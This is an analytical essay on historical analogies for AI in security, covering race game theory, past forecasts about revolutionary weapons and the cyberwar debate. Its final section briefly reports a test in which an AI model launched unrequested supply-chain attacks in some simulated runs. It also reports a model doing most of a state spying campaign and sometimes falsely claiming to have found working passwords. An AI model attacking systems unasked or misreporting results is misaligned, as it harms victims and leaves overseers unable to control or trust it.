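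**Electricity and the Industrial Revolution.** The computer scientist Andrew Ng popularized the phrase "AI is the new electricity", and the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon. If they are right, a lead of a few months in the laboratory matters much less than how widely a country uses AI, and a preventive attack would make little sense.

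The Industrial Revolution is a less reassuring precedent than electricity. Power shifted gradually among the industrial states, but states that had not industrialized fared far worse. In the First Opium War of 1839–42, British steamers helped to defeat China, whose navy had nothing to match them. Relations among the industrial states are the better comparison if the United States and China both adopt AI quickly, and the Opium War is better if one of them falls far behind, but the analogy can't be used to predict which will happen.

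Electricity seems the closest analogy to AI as most firms use it today. The atomic bomb is more useful for studying what governments might do if they came to believe that AI could give them a decisive advantage. Neither analogy accounts for the possibility that AI could do much of the research needed to improve itself.

### An analogy inside a formal model

Analogies also enter forecasts that look purely mathematical. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from the comparison between AGI and nuclear weapons. Because game theory helped strategists think about nuclear weapons, Root applies it to the United States and China as they pursue AGI. His first model is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. The countries' economies grow fastest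 if they cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other, since neither would do better by changing its strategy alone.

These invented payoffs, with the American one first, show why:

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| US cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US sabotages | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Sabotage gives the United States a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if China cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if China also sabotages. China faces the same choice, so both countries sabotage and get 1 each.

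Root then adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated rounds, and the chance of a preemptive strike, each of which makes competition worse. The result for repeated rounds is surprising, because repetition often helps rivals cooperate. Suppose, with the payoffs above, that each side cooperates until the other sabotages and then sabotages for ever. If each round is followed by another with probability p, cooperating is worth 3 ÷ (1 − p) in total, and sabotaging now is worth 4 + p ÷ (1 − p). Cooperating is at least as good if p is at least 1/3. A breakthrough that ended the contest for good would lower p, so a modeller who expects one will be more pessimistic than a modeller who has the long Cold War in mind.

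Finally, Root adds shared risks such as misuse and loss of control, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation. In the example, suppose sabotage by either side costs both sides 2 points. If China cooperates, the United States now gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by sabotaging. If China sabotages, the United States gets −2 by cooperating and −1 by sabotaging. Each side now does best by matching the other's choice, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. Mutual cooperation and mutual sabotage are both equilibria, so the forecast depends on whether each side trusts the other.

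The choice of game can therefore matter more than the algebra used to solve it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that building nuclear weapons was a Prisoner's Dilemma, but that the decision to use them was, under certain assumptions, a stag hunt. Modellers who apply the nuclear case to AI have to decide whether the decision they are modelling is more like building the weapons or using them.

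*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a model to show where the nuclear comparison might fail. Let π be the probability that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, D the cost of disaster if it does not, and I the cost of striking. A strike pays only if the prize is worth at least

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

With π = 0.9, I = 10 and D = 1,000, the prize must be worth about 122 to justify a strike. If D doubles, the threshold rises to about 233, so a worse potential disaster makes a strike less attractive. In the paper's model of the AGI race, D does not affect the threshold because a state cannot reduce the risk of catastrophe by waiting, so leaders could expect a terrible disaster and still race.

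That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about waiting. If one state's delay persuaded its rival to slow down, or gave both more time for safety work, the size of the disaster would matter again. In another model from RAND, the outcome depends on how leaders weigh the perceived benefits and risks of being first. Models like these can show which assumptions a forecast depends on, but evidence for those assumptions has to come from elsewhere.

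### Whether discipline improves forecasts

The usual defense of analogies is that nobody can do without them. Maas doubts that policymakers could avoid them even if they wanted to, since even an apparently neutral definition of AI influences what people pay attention to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes how analogies have long aided discovery. Hatz adds that an analogy can be useful even when the two cases differ greatly. Nuclear history provides concepts such as deterrence, warnings about failed plans, and examples of bold proposals that governments once took seriously.

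A historical analogy can suggest a possibility without showing that it is likely. The Baruch Plan is a reason to consider international control of AI, but it provides almost no evidence about how likely China would be to accept it.

Critics also complain that people in the industry use such comparisons for promotion. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that metaphors and scenarios about AGI attract investment and make acceleration seem legitimate. That would be a reason to check a forecast from someone who profits from it, but it wouldn't show that the forecast is false.

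To use historical analogies in a disciplined way, a forecaster should consider several past cases, including some with different outcomes, and identify what caused each outcome. She should check whether those causes are present now, and decide in advance what evidence would make her drop the comparison. *Analogical reasoning and evidence transfer in evidence-based policy* (2025) sets out similar steps for judging whether a policy that worked in one place will work in another, but it does not test forecasting accuracy.

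Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested a structured method in a 2007 study. They asked experts to list past cases similar to a conflict, rate how similar each was, and match each case's outcome to one of the conflict's possible outcomes. An administrator then applied a rule to derive the forecast, so the experts could not adjust it. Across eight real conflicts, experts using unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, against 28% for guessing. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time, rising to 60% for experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

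This result is encouraging, but the experts may have reached 60% partly because they knew more. Only one of the eight conflicts, about water, was between states, and the others included a nurses' pay dispute and a corporate takeover. The training that improved forecasts in the Good Judgment Project also taught volunteers to look for comparable cases, but it taught other techniques too. Nobody appears to have tested structured analogies on rivalry over a new technology. One of the conditions behind the best result, direct experience of the analogous case, would also be hard to meet for AI, because almost nobody alive was involved in governing the atomic bomb in the 1940s.

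## Past predictions about revolutionary weapons

Many forecasts about AI and war assume that AI will be a revolutionary weapon, one that makes existing forces obsolete or decides a war by itself. Strategists have made similar predictions about other weapons for more than a century. Enough evidence now exists to check their predictions about bombers, nuclear weapons, the computerized warfare of the 1990s, and drones.

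### Bombers

In *The Command of the Air* (1921), the Italian general Giulio Douhet argued that aircraft would fly over the enemy's army and attack cities with explosives, incendiaries and poison gas. He thought defenders would need far more aircraft than the attacker because they couldn't know where the bombers would strike. Terrified civilians would soon force their government to make peace. Douhet concluded that a state should put its money into bombers and keep its army and navy on the defensive.

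In 1937 British officials expected a sixty-day German bombing campaign to kill 600,000 people. German bombs and missiles killed about 60,000 British civilians in all of the Second World War, and Britain kept fighting. Allied bombers killed several hundred thousand German civilians, but German arms production rose until the middle of 1944. Defenders had also developed defences that Douhet had ruled out. They used radar to locate bombers, and German defenders shot down 60 of 291 American bombers in a raid on Schweinfurt in October 1943.

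Bombing did far more damage once the Americans had fighters that could escort the bombers deep into Germany. In 1944 Allied bombers wrecked the plants that made Germany's synthetic fuel. Even so, Germany surrendered only after enemy armies had overrun it. Japan's case fits Douhet's prediction better, because Japan surrendered before an invasion, but by then it faced a naval blockade and a Soviet attack as well as atomic bombs.

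### Nuclear weapons

In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), the American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that the chief purpose of the military had so far been to win wars. "From now on its chief purpose must be to avert them," he wrote. He added that it could have almost no other useful purpose.

Brodie argued that no defence against atomic bombs could be good enough, so only the fear of retaliation would protect a country. On one day in August 1944, the British shot down 97 of 101 German flying bombs. Brodie pointed out that if the other four had been atomic bombs, the survivors in London would not have considered this a good record.

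Brodie was right about the largest wars. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and nuclear-armed states have fought each other only in limited clashes. John Mueller, who foresaw the end of the Cold War, has argued that the great powers would have stayed at peace anyway, and nobody can rerun history to check. Brodie was wrong that armed forces would have almost no use other than preventing war, since the United States was fighting in Korea within four years of his prediction.

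Scholars still dispute whether nuclear weapons eased rivalry. Robert Jervis argued in 1989 that if neither side can escape retaliation, having more weapons than the enemy means little, so rivals can safely relax. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press replied in 2020 that the superpowers still spent heavily on weapons for destroying each other's arsenals and kept competing for allies, because they doubted that the stalemate would last. Jervis thought much of this competition was irrational. Even if he was right, a forecast based on his argument would have predicted less of an arms race than there was.

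### The revolution in military affairs

In the 1970s and 1980s, Soviet theorists argued that networks linking sensors to precise conventional weapons could give the first country to adopt them a more than tenfold advantage. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk, 2026), by a former Ukrainian defence minister, describes how American strategists took up the idea. According to *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment had concluded by the early 1990s that the world was probably entering a "revolution in military affairs" (RMA), in which changes in technology, methods and organization together transform how armies fight. A small force that saw more and hit more accurately was expected to beat a larger one, as the United States seemed to have shown against Iraq in 1991.

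Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution thought enthusiasts' claims about new military technology were inflated. Computing power was doubling every 18 to 24 months, and enthusiasts expected other military technologies to improve at a similar pace. Some thought light vehicles travelling at up to 200 km/h would replace tanks, or that new sensors would make the oceans transparent. But light and most radio waves cannot penetrate more than 100 to 200 metres of water.

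In 2000, O'Hanlon forecast how much 29 technologies would change by 2020. "Moderate" change meant an improvement of up to a few tens of percent, "high" meant perhaps 50 to 100%, and "revolutionary" meant that armed forces could do important things they could not attempt before. O'Hanlon graded these forecasts in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (2018).

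| Forecast in 2000 | Number of technologies | Verdict in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary | 2 (computer hardware and software) | Both correct |
| High | 8 | None correct: seven changed only moderately, and robotics was revolutionary |
| Moderate | 19 | 17 correct; change was high in missiles and in radar and radio sensors |

O'Hanlon gave himself an A-minus. That is fair for his main claim, that most military technology would change slowly, but he was correct for only 19 of the 29 technologies (66%). Answering "moderate" every time would have been correct for 24 (83%), but would have missed all three revolutions, two of which O'Hanlon foresaw. His list also omits vulnerability to cyberattack, which he now considers possibly the most important development of the period, so his score doesn't reflect what may be his biggest mistake.

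In 2003, American forces defeated Iraq's army within weeks, fighting much as the enthusiasts had hoped. They then spent years fighting insurgents armed with rifles and homemade bombs. O'Hanlon points out that no sensor could reliably find enemy infantry at a distance.

### Drones

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) tested three popular claims made by drone enthusiasts: that drones evade air defences and so favour the attacker, that they are cheap enough to let weak armies match strong ones, and that they make close combat unnecessary. The paper argued that air warfare has been a contest between hiding and finding since at least the 1960s, and that drones have not ended it. Air defences and jamming can stop drones, and an army needs skilled crews and expensive supporting systems to use them well. The wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, which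 enthusiasts had cited as proof, fitted this view better.

Stephen Biddle, an American specialist on land warfare, made a similar argument about Ukraine in Military Times (2023). Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of their original tanks in a year and a half. But Germany lost 113% of its initial tank force in 1943, as factories kept building more, and few people called the tank obsolete. Biddle also estimated that Ukrainian artillery, with drones finding targets, caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, compared with three in the Second World War and two in the First. He saw this as steady growth of about 0.05 casualties per hundred rounds each year. His rounded figures give about 0.04 a year between the world wars and 0.06 since then, and three data points are too few to rule out an acceleration.

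Biddle's assumption that artillery caused 85% of Russian casualties was reasonable in August 2023 but soon went out of date. A brigade commander quoted by ChinaTalk put artillery's share at 90% that summer and later attributed 80% of casualties to drones. Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* cites a French institute's estimate that drones caused less than 10% of casualties in 2022 and up to 80% in 2025. Ukrainian figures in the Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026) attribute about 71% of Russian casualties in September 2026 to drones (32,739 of 46,230). Ukrainian units can exchange points earned for verified hits for equipment, which gives them a reason to claim as many hits as possible. But Latvian intelligence similarly estimates that drones cause 70 to 80% of casualties on both sides.

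The drones responsible are mostly small "first-person-view" models, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. They often cost a few hundred dollars. Calcara and colleagues had studied only large drones, of 600 kilograms or more. NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026) describes a belt 10 to 20 miles wide on either side of the front where drones attack almost anything that moves. One group of soldiers took four hours to walk a kilometre. In many places Ukraine has fewer than ten soldiers per mile of front, and they serve mainly as spotters for drone pilots further back.

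| Claim about drones | Large drones, up to 2021 | Small drones in Ukraine, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| They favour the attacker | No: air defences and jamming stop them | No: they make movement deadly, which helps the defender |
| They let weak armies match strong ones | No: they need costly support and skilled crews | Partly: Ukraine holds a long front with few soldiers, but Russia also makes millions of drones |
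| They end close combat | No: troops can hide on the ground | Partly: drones cause most casualties, but infantry still take and hold ground |

Whether this amounts to a revolution depends on the definition. Zagorodnyuk defines a revolution as new weapons making established doctrines unreliable, and Ukraine qualifies because armies there can no longer mass troops and vehicles for an attack. In *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion*, Pettyjohn (2024) concluded that drones had not fundamentally changed the character of war and would not determine who won. Her first conclusion now looks doubtful, but her second has held up so far. Russia captured only 4,831 square kilometres in 2025, about 0.8% of Ukraine, according to an estimate in Dagens' *Up to 9 out of 10 Russian soldiers killed* (2026). According to the Latvian assessment reported in Dagens'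 *Report states that one kind of weapon is responsible*, drones make tactical fighting more dynamic but a strategic breakthrough less likely.

### Why forecasters got them wrong

Past predictions about revolutionary weapons ignored countermeasures. Former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin warned in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, by Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, finds that most writers on new military technologies have assumed, without testing the idea, that these technologies make attacking easier. In Ukraine, the Russians learned to jam the satellite signals that guide American HIMARS rockets, and both sides hang nets to catch drones.

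However, a countermeasure matters only if it is effective enough against the weapon it faces. A defender who shoots down 10% of the bombers in each raid leaves the attacker with about 35% of its force after ten raids (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), unless the attacker can replace its losses. The same defence would be useless against atomic bombs. Brodie's forecast was more accurate than Douhet's largely because Brodie asked how effective a defence would have to be.

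**Past predictions underrated organization and tactics.** O'Hanlon says he misjudged robotics because he looked at technologies one at a time, whereas the American military combined small computers, sensors and aircraft because it urgently needed drones after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Melcher (2026) argues that the real revolution in Ukraine is how quickly its forces study and respond to the enemy's latest changes, and that drones are no more revolutionary than anti-tank missiles were. Enthusiasts underrate organization and tactics when they credit a weapon with results that depend on how an army uses it, as do sceptics who judge a weapon before armies have learned to use it.

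Past forecasters confused battlefield effects with political ones. Douhet assumed that enough destruction would make a government give in. A NATO official quoted in Lidovky.cz's *Bezprecedentní krveprolití* (2026) says that Russia suffered 455,000 casualties and recruited about 415,000 soldiers between the start of 2026 and early December. Drones caused most of the losses, but the official says Moscow is willing to accept increasing losses for shrinking gains.

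In the late 1990s, American planners developed "net-centric warfare", in which every unit shares what its sensors detect, but they never fully put it into practice. Zagorodnyuk says that Ukraine has now built a version of it. Ukraine's Delta system combines reports from drones, satellites and soldiers, and sometimes only seconds pass between spotting a target and firing at it. The enthusiasts of the 1990s may therefore have been right about how warfare would change but about 25 years too early. The timing mattered because many Western governments cut their stockpiles of shells in the meantime.

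### Whether the list is biased

Sceptics tend to choose examples that suit them. The Modern War Institute at West Point lists gunpowder, machine guns, tanks, strategic bombers, precision-guided munitions and cyber weapons as innovations that people expected to make older forms of military power obsolete, and says that none did. This test is too demanding, because gunpowder could transform warfare and politics without making every older weapon obsolete. Zagorodnyuk cites the historians Michael Roberts and Geoffrey Parker, who argued that firearms transformed both armies and states in early modern Europe.

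People also forget forecasts that came true, because the result soon seems obvious. In 1898 the Polish banker Jan Bloch correctly predicted that modern rifles and smokeless powder would make attacks across open ground ruinous and drive armies into trenches. Brose, in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, an earlier essay with the same title as Zagorodnyuk's, calls his foresight stunning. But Bloch also wrongly thought that a war between great powers had become practically impossible because it would ruin everyone involved. Sceptics have been badly wrong too. In 1945 Admiral William Leahy, who called himself an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

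Sceptics of drones underestimated how cheap and numerous accurate weapons would become. Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022 and 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. A specialist interviewed by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) says defenders have been firing missiles worth $500,000 to $1 million at larger drones worth $20,000 to $30,000. Each missile therefore costs 17 to 50 times as much as its target, so a defender could hit every drone and still run out of missiles or money. Cheap interceptor drones may eventually close this gap.

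O'Hanlon's list of 29 technologies is a better sample than a list of famous mistakes, because he drew it up before he knew the results. Three of them (about 10%) changed in a revolutionary way in twenty years, though this figure is rough because the categories are arbitrary and he graded himself. Two of the three were computer hardware and software, and the third, robotics, advanced largely because of them. The low rate of revolutions in weapons generally is therefore weaker evidence that AI won't be revolutionary. O'Hanlon thought that computing, robotics and AI might make 2020 to 2040 more revolutionary than the previous twenty years.

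### Whether the same limits would apply to AGI

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects AGI to give the first country that has it real military advantages, but smaller ones than most people imagine. AGI could help by making better or faster decisions, and he sees limits to both.

Better decisions give only a limited advantage against a competent enemy, who avoids being predictable. Suppose an attacker can strike in the north or the south, and the defender can guard only one. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, even a perfectly intelligent attacker will find the unguarded side only half the time. Weisiger adds that Germany's victory over France in 1940 was a gamble that could have ended with the German army cut off. An AGI might find the best gamble, but it could still lose. Intelligence also cannot "reason around a well-prepared defense"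 by troops who are dispersed and hidden.

This argument assumes that the defender's choice stays secret. If AGI could analyse satellite images and intercepted messages well enough to identify the guarded side 80% of the time, the attacker would succeed 80% of the time, even if the coin toss were perfectly random.

AGI might be fast enough to direct swarms of drones that overwhelm local defences. Weisiger answers that every innovation leads the other side to look for a counter, as in Ukraine, and that any system giving one side a large advantage becomes the enemy's main target. The attacker would have to keep replacing what it lost, so its manufacturing capacity would limit what AGI could achieve. He agrees with Fearon that nuclear weapons would still deter attacks on a state's core interests. Even a decisive conventional victory might not bring the political result the winner wanted, as the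 United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

The weakest premise in this argument is that the enemy can adapt in time. Ukraine and Russia often counter each other's innovations within months or weeks, and occasionally within days. But both had years to learn, along a front that hardly moved, and both could buy similar parts. France didn't have time to adapt in 1940, because it fell in six weeks. Countries at peace can be slow to adapt even when they can see what is coming. Zagorodnyuk says that war games and exercises in 2025 revealed a "shocking lack of preparedness" in NATO for the kind of fighting it had been watching in Ukraine for more than three years.

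The defender's security depends on how fast it adapts compared with the attacker. In a hypothetical case, an attacker introduces a new method every twelve weeks and the defender takes four weeks to counter each one, so the defender is vulnerable for a third of the time. If AGI cuts the attacker's interval to four weeks, the defender is always vulnerable, even though it adapts as quickly as before. Building new hardware that often would be very hard, but an attacker might only need to change the software in drones it already has.

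An article in Small Wars Journal goes further, though it presents a scenario rather than evidence. It describes a war between two militaries with AGI in which any side that pauses for human decisions is destroyed at once. Zagorodnyuk wrote in April 2026 that fully autonomous weapons were still immature and that people supplied much of the intelligence behind drone warfare. Weisiger's argument is therefore strongest for the first years of military AGI and for rivals that have their own advanced AI. It is weaker for a state that is far behind in AI, particularly one without nuclear weapons.

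Weisiger concludes that AGI is unlikely to cause preventive wars unless leaders believe exaggerated claims about it. Leaders have believed exaggerated claims about weapons before. Fear of German bombers was one reason Britain gave way to Hitler at Munich in 1938, two years before the Blitz showed that the official forecasts had been far too high. The mistaken forecasts made Britain more cautious, but a government that expected a rival's AGI to leave it no time to adapt might attack first.

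## The dispute over a cyber revolution

Cyber weapons are the closest recent parallel to AI. They are also a digital technology that experts declared strategically unprecedented, and more than thirty years have since passed, so that claim can be checked. A cyber operation exploits flaws in computer systems to spy on an adversary, or to disrupt or damage whatever the computers control.

### The revolutionary claim

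In *Cyberwar Is Coming!* (1993), Arquilla and Ronfeldt, two analysts at the American research institute RAND, made the best-known early prediction. They wrote that the side that knew more would have decisive advantages in future wars, and that neither mass nor mobility would decide the outcome. They were thinking of armies, and their argument resembled the one for a revolution in military affairs. Over the next two decades, concern shifted to attacks on civilian life. In 2012 the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, warned of a "cyber-Pearl Harbor". By 2016, 73% of Americans considered cyberterrorism a critical threat, according to a survey cited by E-International Relations.

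Kello (2013) brought the argument into IR theory in *The Meaning of the Cyber Revolution*. He thought that cyberweapons had widened the range of harm possible between war and peace. He and like-minded writers based their case on four mechanisms. Attack is easier than defence, because a hacker needs only one flaw and the defender has to worry about all of them. Attackers can hide their identity by working through other people's computers. This weakens deterrence, since a government can't punish an attacker it can't identify. And the tools are cheap enough for criminals, activists and militant groups to threaten states.

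Attackers who can hide are harder to deter because a lower chance of getting caught requires a larger penalty. If an attack is worth 10 to the attacker and the chance of getting caught is 90%, any penalty above about 11 (10 ÷ 0.9) makes the attack unprofitable. If the chance is only 10%, the penalty has to exceed 100.

In *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), Lindsay and Kello argued over what past cyberattacks prove. Kello's favourite example was Estonia in 2007, when attackers flooded government and bank websites with traffic during a dispute with Russia. He pointed out that Estonian officials considered invoking NATO's collective defence clause, so hackers outside any government's control might have set off a crisis between nuclear powers. He conceded that hacking had so far caused no deaths or destruction on the scale of war.

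### Why sceptics expected less

In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013), Thomas Rid starts from the Prussian strategist Carl von Clausewitz's view that an act of war is violent, forces an enemy to do something, and serves a political purpose. Rid found no cyber attack that met all three conditions, and he classed the known ones as sabotage, espionage or subversion. His definition is sensible, but it settles little about how dangerous cyber attacks are. Erik Gartzke objected in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that hacking could make war obsolete without counting as war, as long as it achieved the same ends.

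Gartzke argued that it can't. He thought the pessimists assumed attackers would do whatever they could, without asking what they would gain. States use force to seize something or to frighten an opponent into giving way. Hackers can't occupy territory, and engineers can usually repair a power grid or a phone network quickly. Gartzke imagined Japan attacking Pearl Harbor with bombs that disabled ships for only a few days or weeks. Unless it then invaded the American mainland, Japan would have started a total war and gained almost nothing. He concluded that cyber attacks are useful mainly alongside conventional force, so they help states that are already strong.

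Cyberattacks are also hard to use as threats. A government that proves it can switch off an enemy's phones shows the enemy what to fix. Gartzke calls such capabilities "use and lose". By contrast, the United States could reveal in the 1990s that it had stealth aircraft without making them much less effective. Anonymity also hurts the attacker, because the target cannot surrender to an unknown enemy.

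Criminal gangs avoid part of this problem by encrypting the victim's data first and then selling the key, so the victim doesn't have to believe a threat about the future. Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, paid about $4.4 million in 2021. But governments have more reason than companies to refuse, and Costa Rica refused in 2022 after a gang crippled its finance ministry.

Jon Lindsay disputed the claim that cyberattacks are cheap. His main case is Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and was discovered in 2010. Lindsay cites a report that George W. Bush's administration authorized $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. That figure covers more than Stuxnet, but it leaves out the expertise American and Israeli intelligence agencies already had. Iran had neglected basic precautions, such as changing default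 passwords. Even so, the attackers spent years on planning and reconnaissance, and they lowered the plant's efficiency instead of wrecking it. Lindsay takes this as a sign that they feared getting caught.

Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), turned these observations into a general theory. Hackers depend on secrecy, because a victim who discovers them can delete their software and close the hole. They also depend on systems that somebody else designed. As a result they face a trade-off between three things they want:

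- speed, the time from starting an operation to producing an effect;
- intensity, how severe the effect is and how many targets it reaches;
- control over the system they have entered and over what happens next.

A hacker in a hurry has less time to study the target and makes more mistakes. One who wants a bigger effect has to enter more systems, which makes discovery more likely. If each network had an independent 1% chance of noticing the intruder, the hacker would stay hidden in 100 networks about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), but in 500 networks less than 1% of the time. Being careful helps with control but takes longer and usually means fewer targets. Stuxnet took about five years to develop and still spread to computers far from Natanz, which is how a Belarusian antivirus company found it.

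### What attackers have achieved

Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness counted publicly known cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011. Only 20 of 126 pairs of rivals had used cyber attacks against each other, and most of the attacks were minor and between neighbours. The count leaves out undiscovered and undisclosed incidents, so it is better evidence about sabotage, which victims usually notice, than about spying.

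Kello argued that the lack of cyber catastrophes does not show that cyberweapons are weak. Nobody infers from the absence of nuclear attacks that nuclear weapons are weak, he wrote, and fear of retaliation may also be restraining hackers. This is possible, but it would mean that deterrence works better in cyberspace than the revolutionary thesis implies, which undercuts another part of his case.

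Maschmeyer tested his theory on five Russian operations against Ukraine, a much weaker neighbour that Russian hackers knew well.

| Operation | Development time | Effect | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Disrupted the commission's computers | Staff restored them within 20 hours, in time for the election |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Cut off electricity | Engineers restored it within 6 hours |
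| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Cut off electricity, with only part of the intended effect | Over within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Disabled perhaps 500,000 computers in Ukraine | Spread to 65 countries, including Russia |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Encrypted data at about 200 targets | Temporary and minor |

NotPetya did the most damage. Sandworm, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence, hid the malware in an update to popular Ukrainian accounting software, and it then spread by itself and destroyed data. Maschmeyer puts the cost at about 0.5% of Ukraine's GDP that year. But the attackers lost control of the malware, and the victims included the Russian state oil company Rosneft. Ukraine kept its plans for closer ties with the European Union, which Russia wanted it to abandon.

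The five cases fit the theory fairly well, though Sandworm carried out four of them, so they are hardly independent. Maschmeyer also treats BadRabbit as an example of better control, which is odd because 65% of its victims were in Russia. Half a percent of GDP is a lot of damage for six months' work, even if it changed no policy.

NotPetya also suggests that investigators can attribute cyberattacks, but slowly. The American and British governments publicly blamed Russia in February 2018, eight months after the attack, and in October 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian intelligence officers over it and other attacks. Russia attempted further attacks despite being punished.

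Maschmeyer wrote in 2021 that Sandworm had given up disruptive attacks on Ukraine after 2017. Sandworm resumed them with the full-scale invasion of February 2022. About an hour before Russian troops crossed the border, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network run by the American company Viasat and used by Ukrainian forces. The attack also cut off remote access to about 5,800 German wind turbines. Microsoft counted nearly 40 destructive attacks on Ukrainian organizations in the first six weeks or so of the invasion. In April, Ukrainian defenders stopped an attempt to black out part of the grid.

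The Viasat attack is what Gartzke would have expected, because a strong state used it to support an invasion and the advantage was brief. Russia still failed to take Kyiv, and its missiles and drones have since done far more harm to the Ukrainian grid than its hackers have.

In December 2023 hackers attacked Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and cut off about 24 million subscribers, some of them for days. Illia Vitiuk, then head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, told Reuters that the hackers had been inside the network since at least May. He also said the attack had little effect on the military. Months of preparation had allowed the hackers to achieve an intense effect, as Maschmeyer's theory predicts, but the company restored service in little more than a week.

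The record in Ukraine doesn't prove that cyber weapons are weak in general. Ukraine had been defending itself against Russian hackers for eight years and had help from Western governments and companies, and Russia may have spared some networks that it expected to control within days. Still, the success of Ukraine's determined defence is evidence against the claim that attack is far easier than defence.

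### Gains that never amount to war

Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022) that both camps looked for the wrong thing, because states mostly use hacking to take what they want without threatening anyone. Networks constantly connect rivals, and new flaws keep appearing, so a state can keep stealing secrets, money and technology in small amounts. No single theft justifies a war, but together the thefts may shift the balance of power. If this is right, a defender should disrupt intruders continually instead of waiting to retaliate. The United States adopted a strategy of this kind, "persistent engagement", in 2018.

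North Korea is probably the best example of a state gaining from cyber operations without coercing anyone. According to the FBI, its hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from a single exchange, Bybit, in February 2025. That is a large sum for a poor country under sanctions.

Whether such gains accumulate depends on how long they last. Suppose a rival causes a loss of 0.5% of GDP every year for ten years. The victim's economy ends up about 5% smaller if it never recovers any of the loss (0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.951), but is never more than 0.5% smaller if it recovers fully each time. Stolen secrets are even harder to value, and Lindsay argues that espionage is only one of many inputs to an industry or a policy. Unless persistence theorists say in advance how large a gain they expect and by when, they can respond to any disappointing result by saying the gains are still accumulating.

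Maschmeyer accepts that hackers can do harm without a war but thinks persistence theorists expect too much from hacking. He argues in *Why Cyber War Is Subversive, and How that Limits its Strategic Value* (2021) that persistent engagement responds to an overestimated threat, and in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) that cyber operations tend to become less effective as a state's goals become more important and urgent. His view is partly compatible with theirs, because stealing money a little at a time is neither urgent nor very risky.

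### Whether AI reopens the question

Several of the sceptics' arguments assume that skilled hackers are scarce. If AI can do an expert hacker's work, those arguments become weaker, but others are unaffected.

| Limit on cyber attacks | Depends on scarce skill? | What capable AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| High cost and long preparation (Lindsay) | Mostly | More states and groups could attempt difficult attacks |
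| Trade-off among speed, intensity and control (Maschmeyer) | Partly | Faster reconnaissance and fewer mistakes, though wide attacks would still risk discovery |
| "Use and lose" threats (Gartzke) | Partly | An attacker could reveal one flaw and keep others in reserve |
| Temporary damage (Gartzke) | Very little | Attackers might strike again before repairs are finished |
| War must be violent (Rid) | No | Nothing |

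Maschmeyer's trade-off between speed, intensity and control holds for a given level of skill. A more skilled hacker still faces it, but can get more of all three than a less skilled one. Maschmeyer allows that hackers who are both exceptionally skilled and exceptionally lucky might escape the limits, and AI could make such skill common, but not such luck.

Developers' own assessments suggest that this kind of skill is becoming less scarce. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as a "High" cyber risk as a precaution. In September, its *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level. The company's 2025 framework reserved that level for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

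The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined a version of Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, the model attacked through the software supply chain, as NotPetya did, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Nobody had asked for the attack, which raises a separate question about control.

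Some evidence also comes from real operations. Anthropic, another AI developer, reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to do 80 to 90% of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organizations. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work.

These results measure what an attacker could do, so they don't rebut Gartzke's argument about what an attacker would gain. They also leave out the defender, who can use the same models to find and fix flaws. In the earlier example, if AI cuts each network's chance of noticing an intruder from 1% to 0.5%, the hacker's chance of staying hidden in all 100 networks rises from 37% to about 61%. If the defenders' AI then raises each network's chance of noticing to 2%, the hacker's chance of staying hidden drops to 13%.

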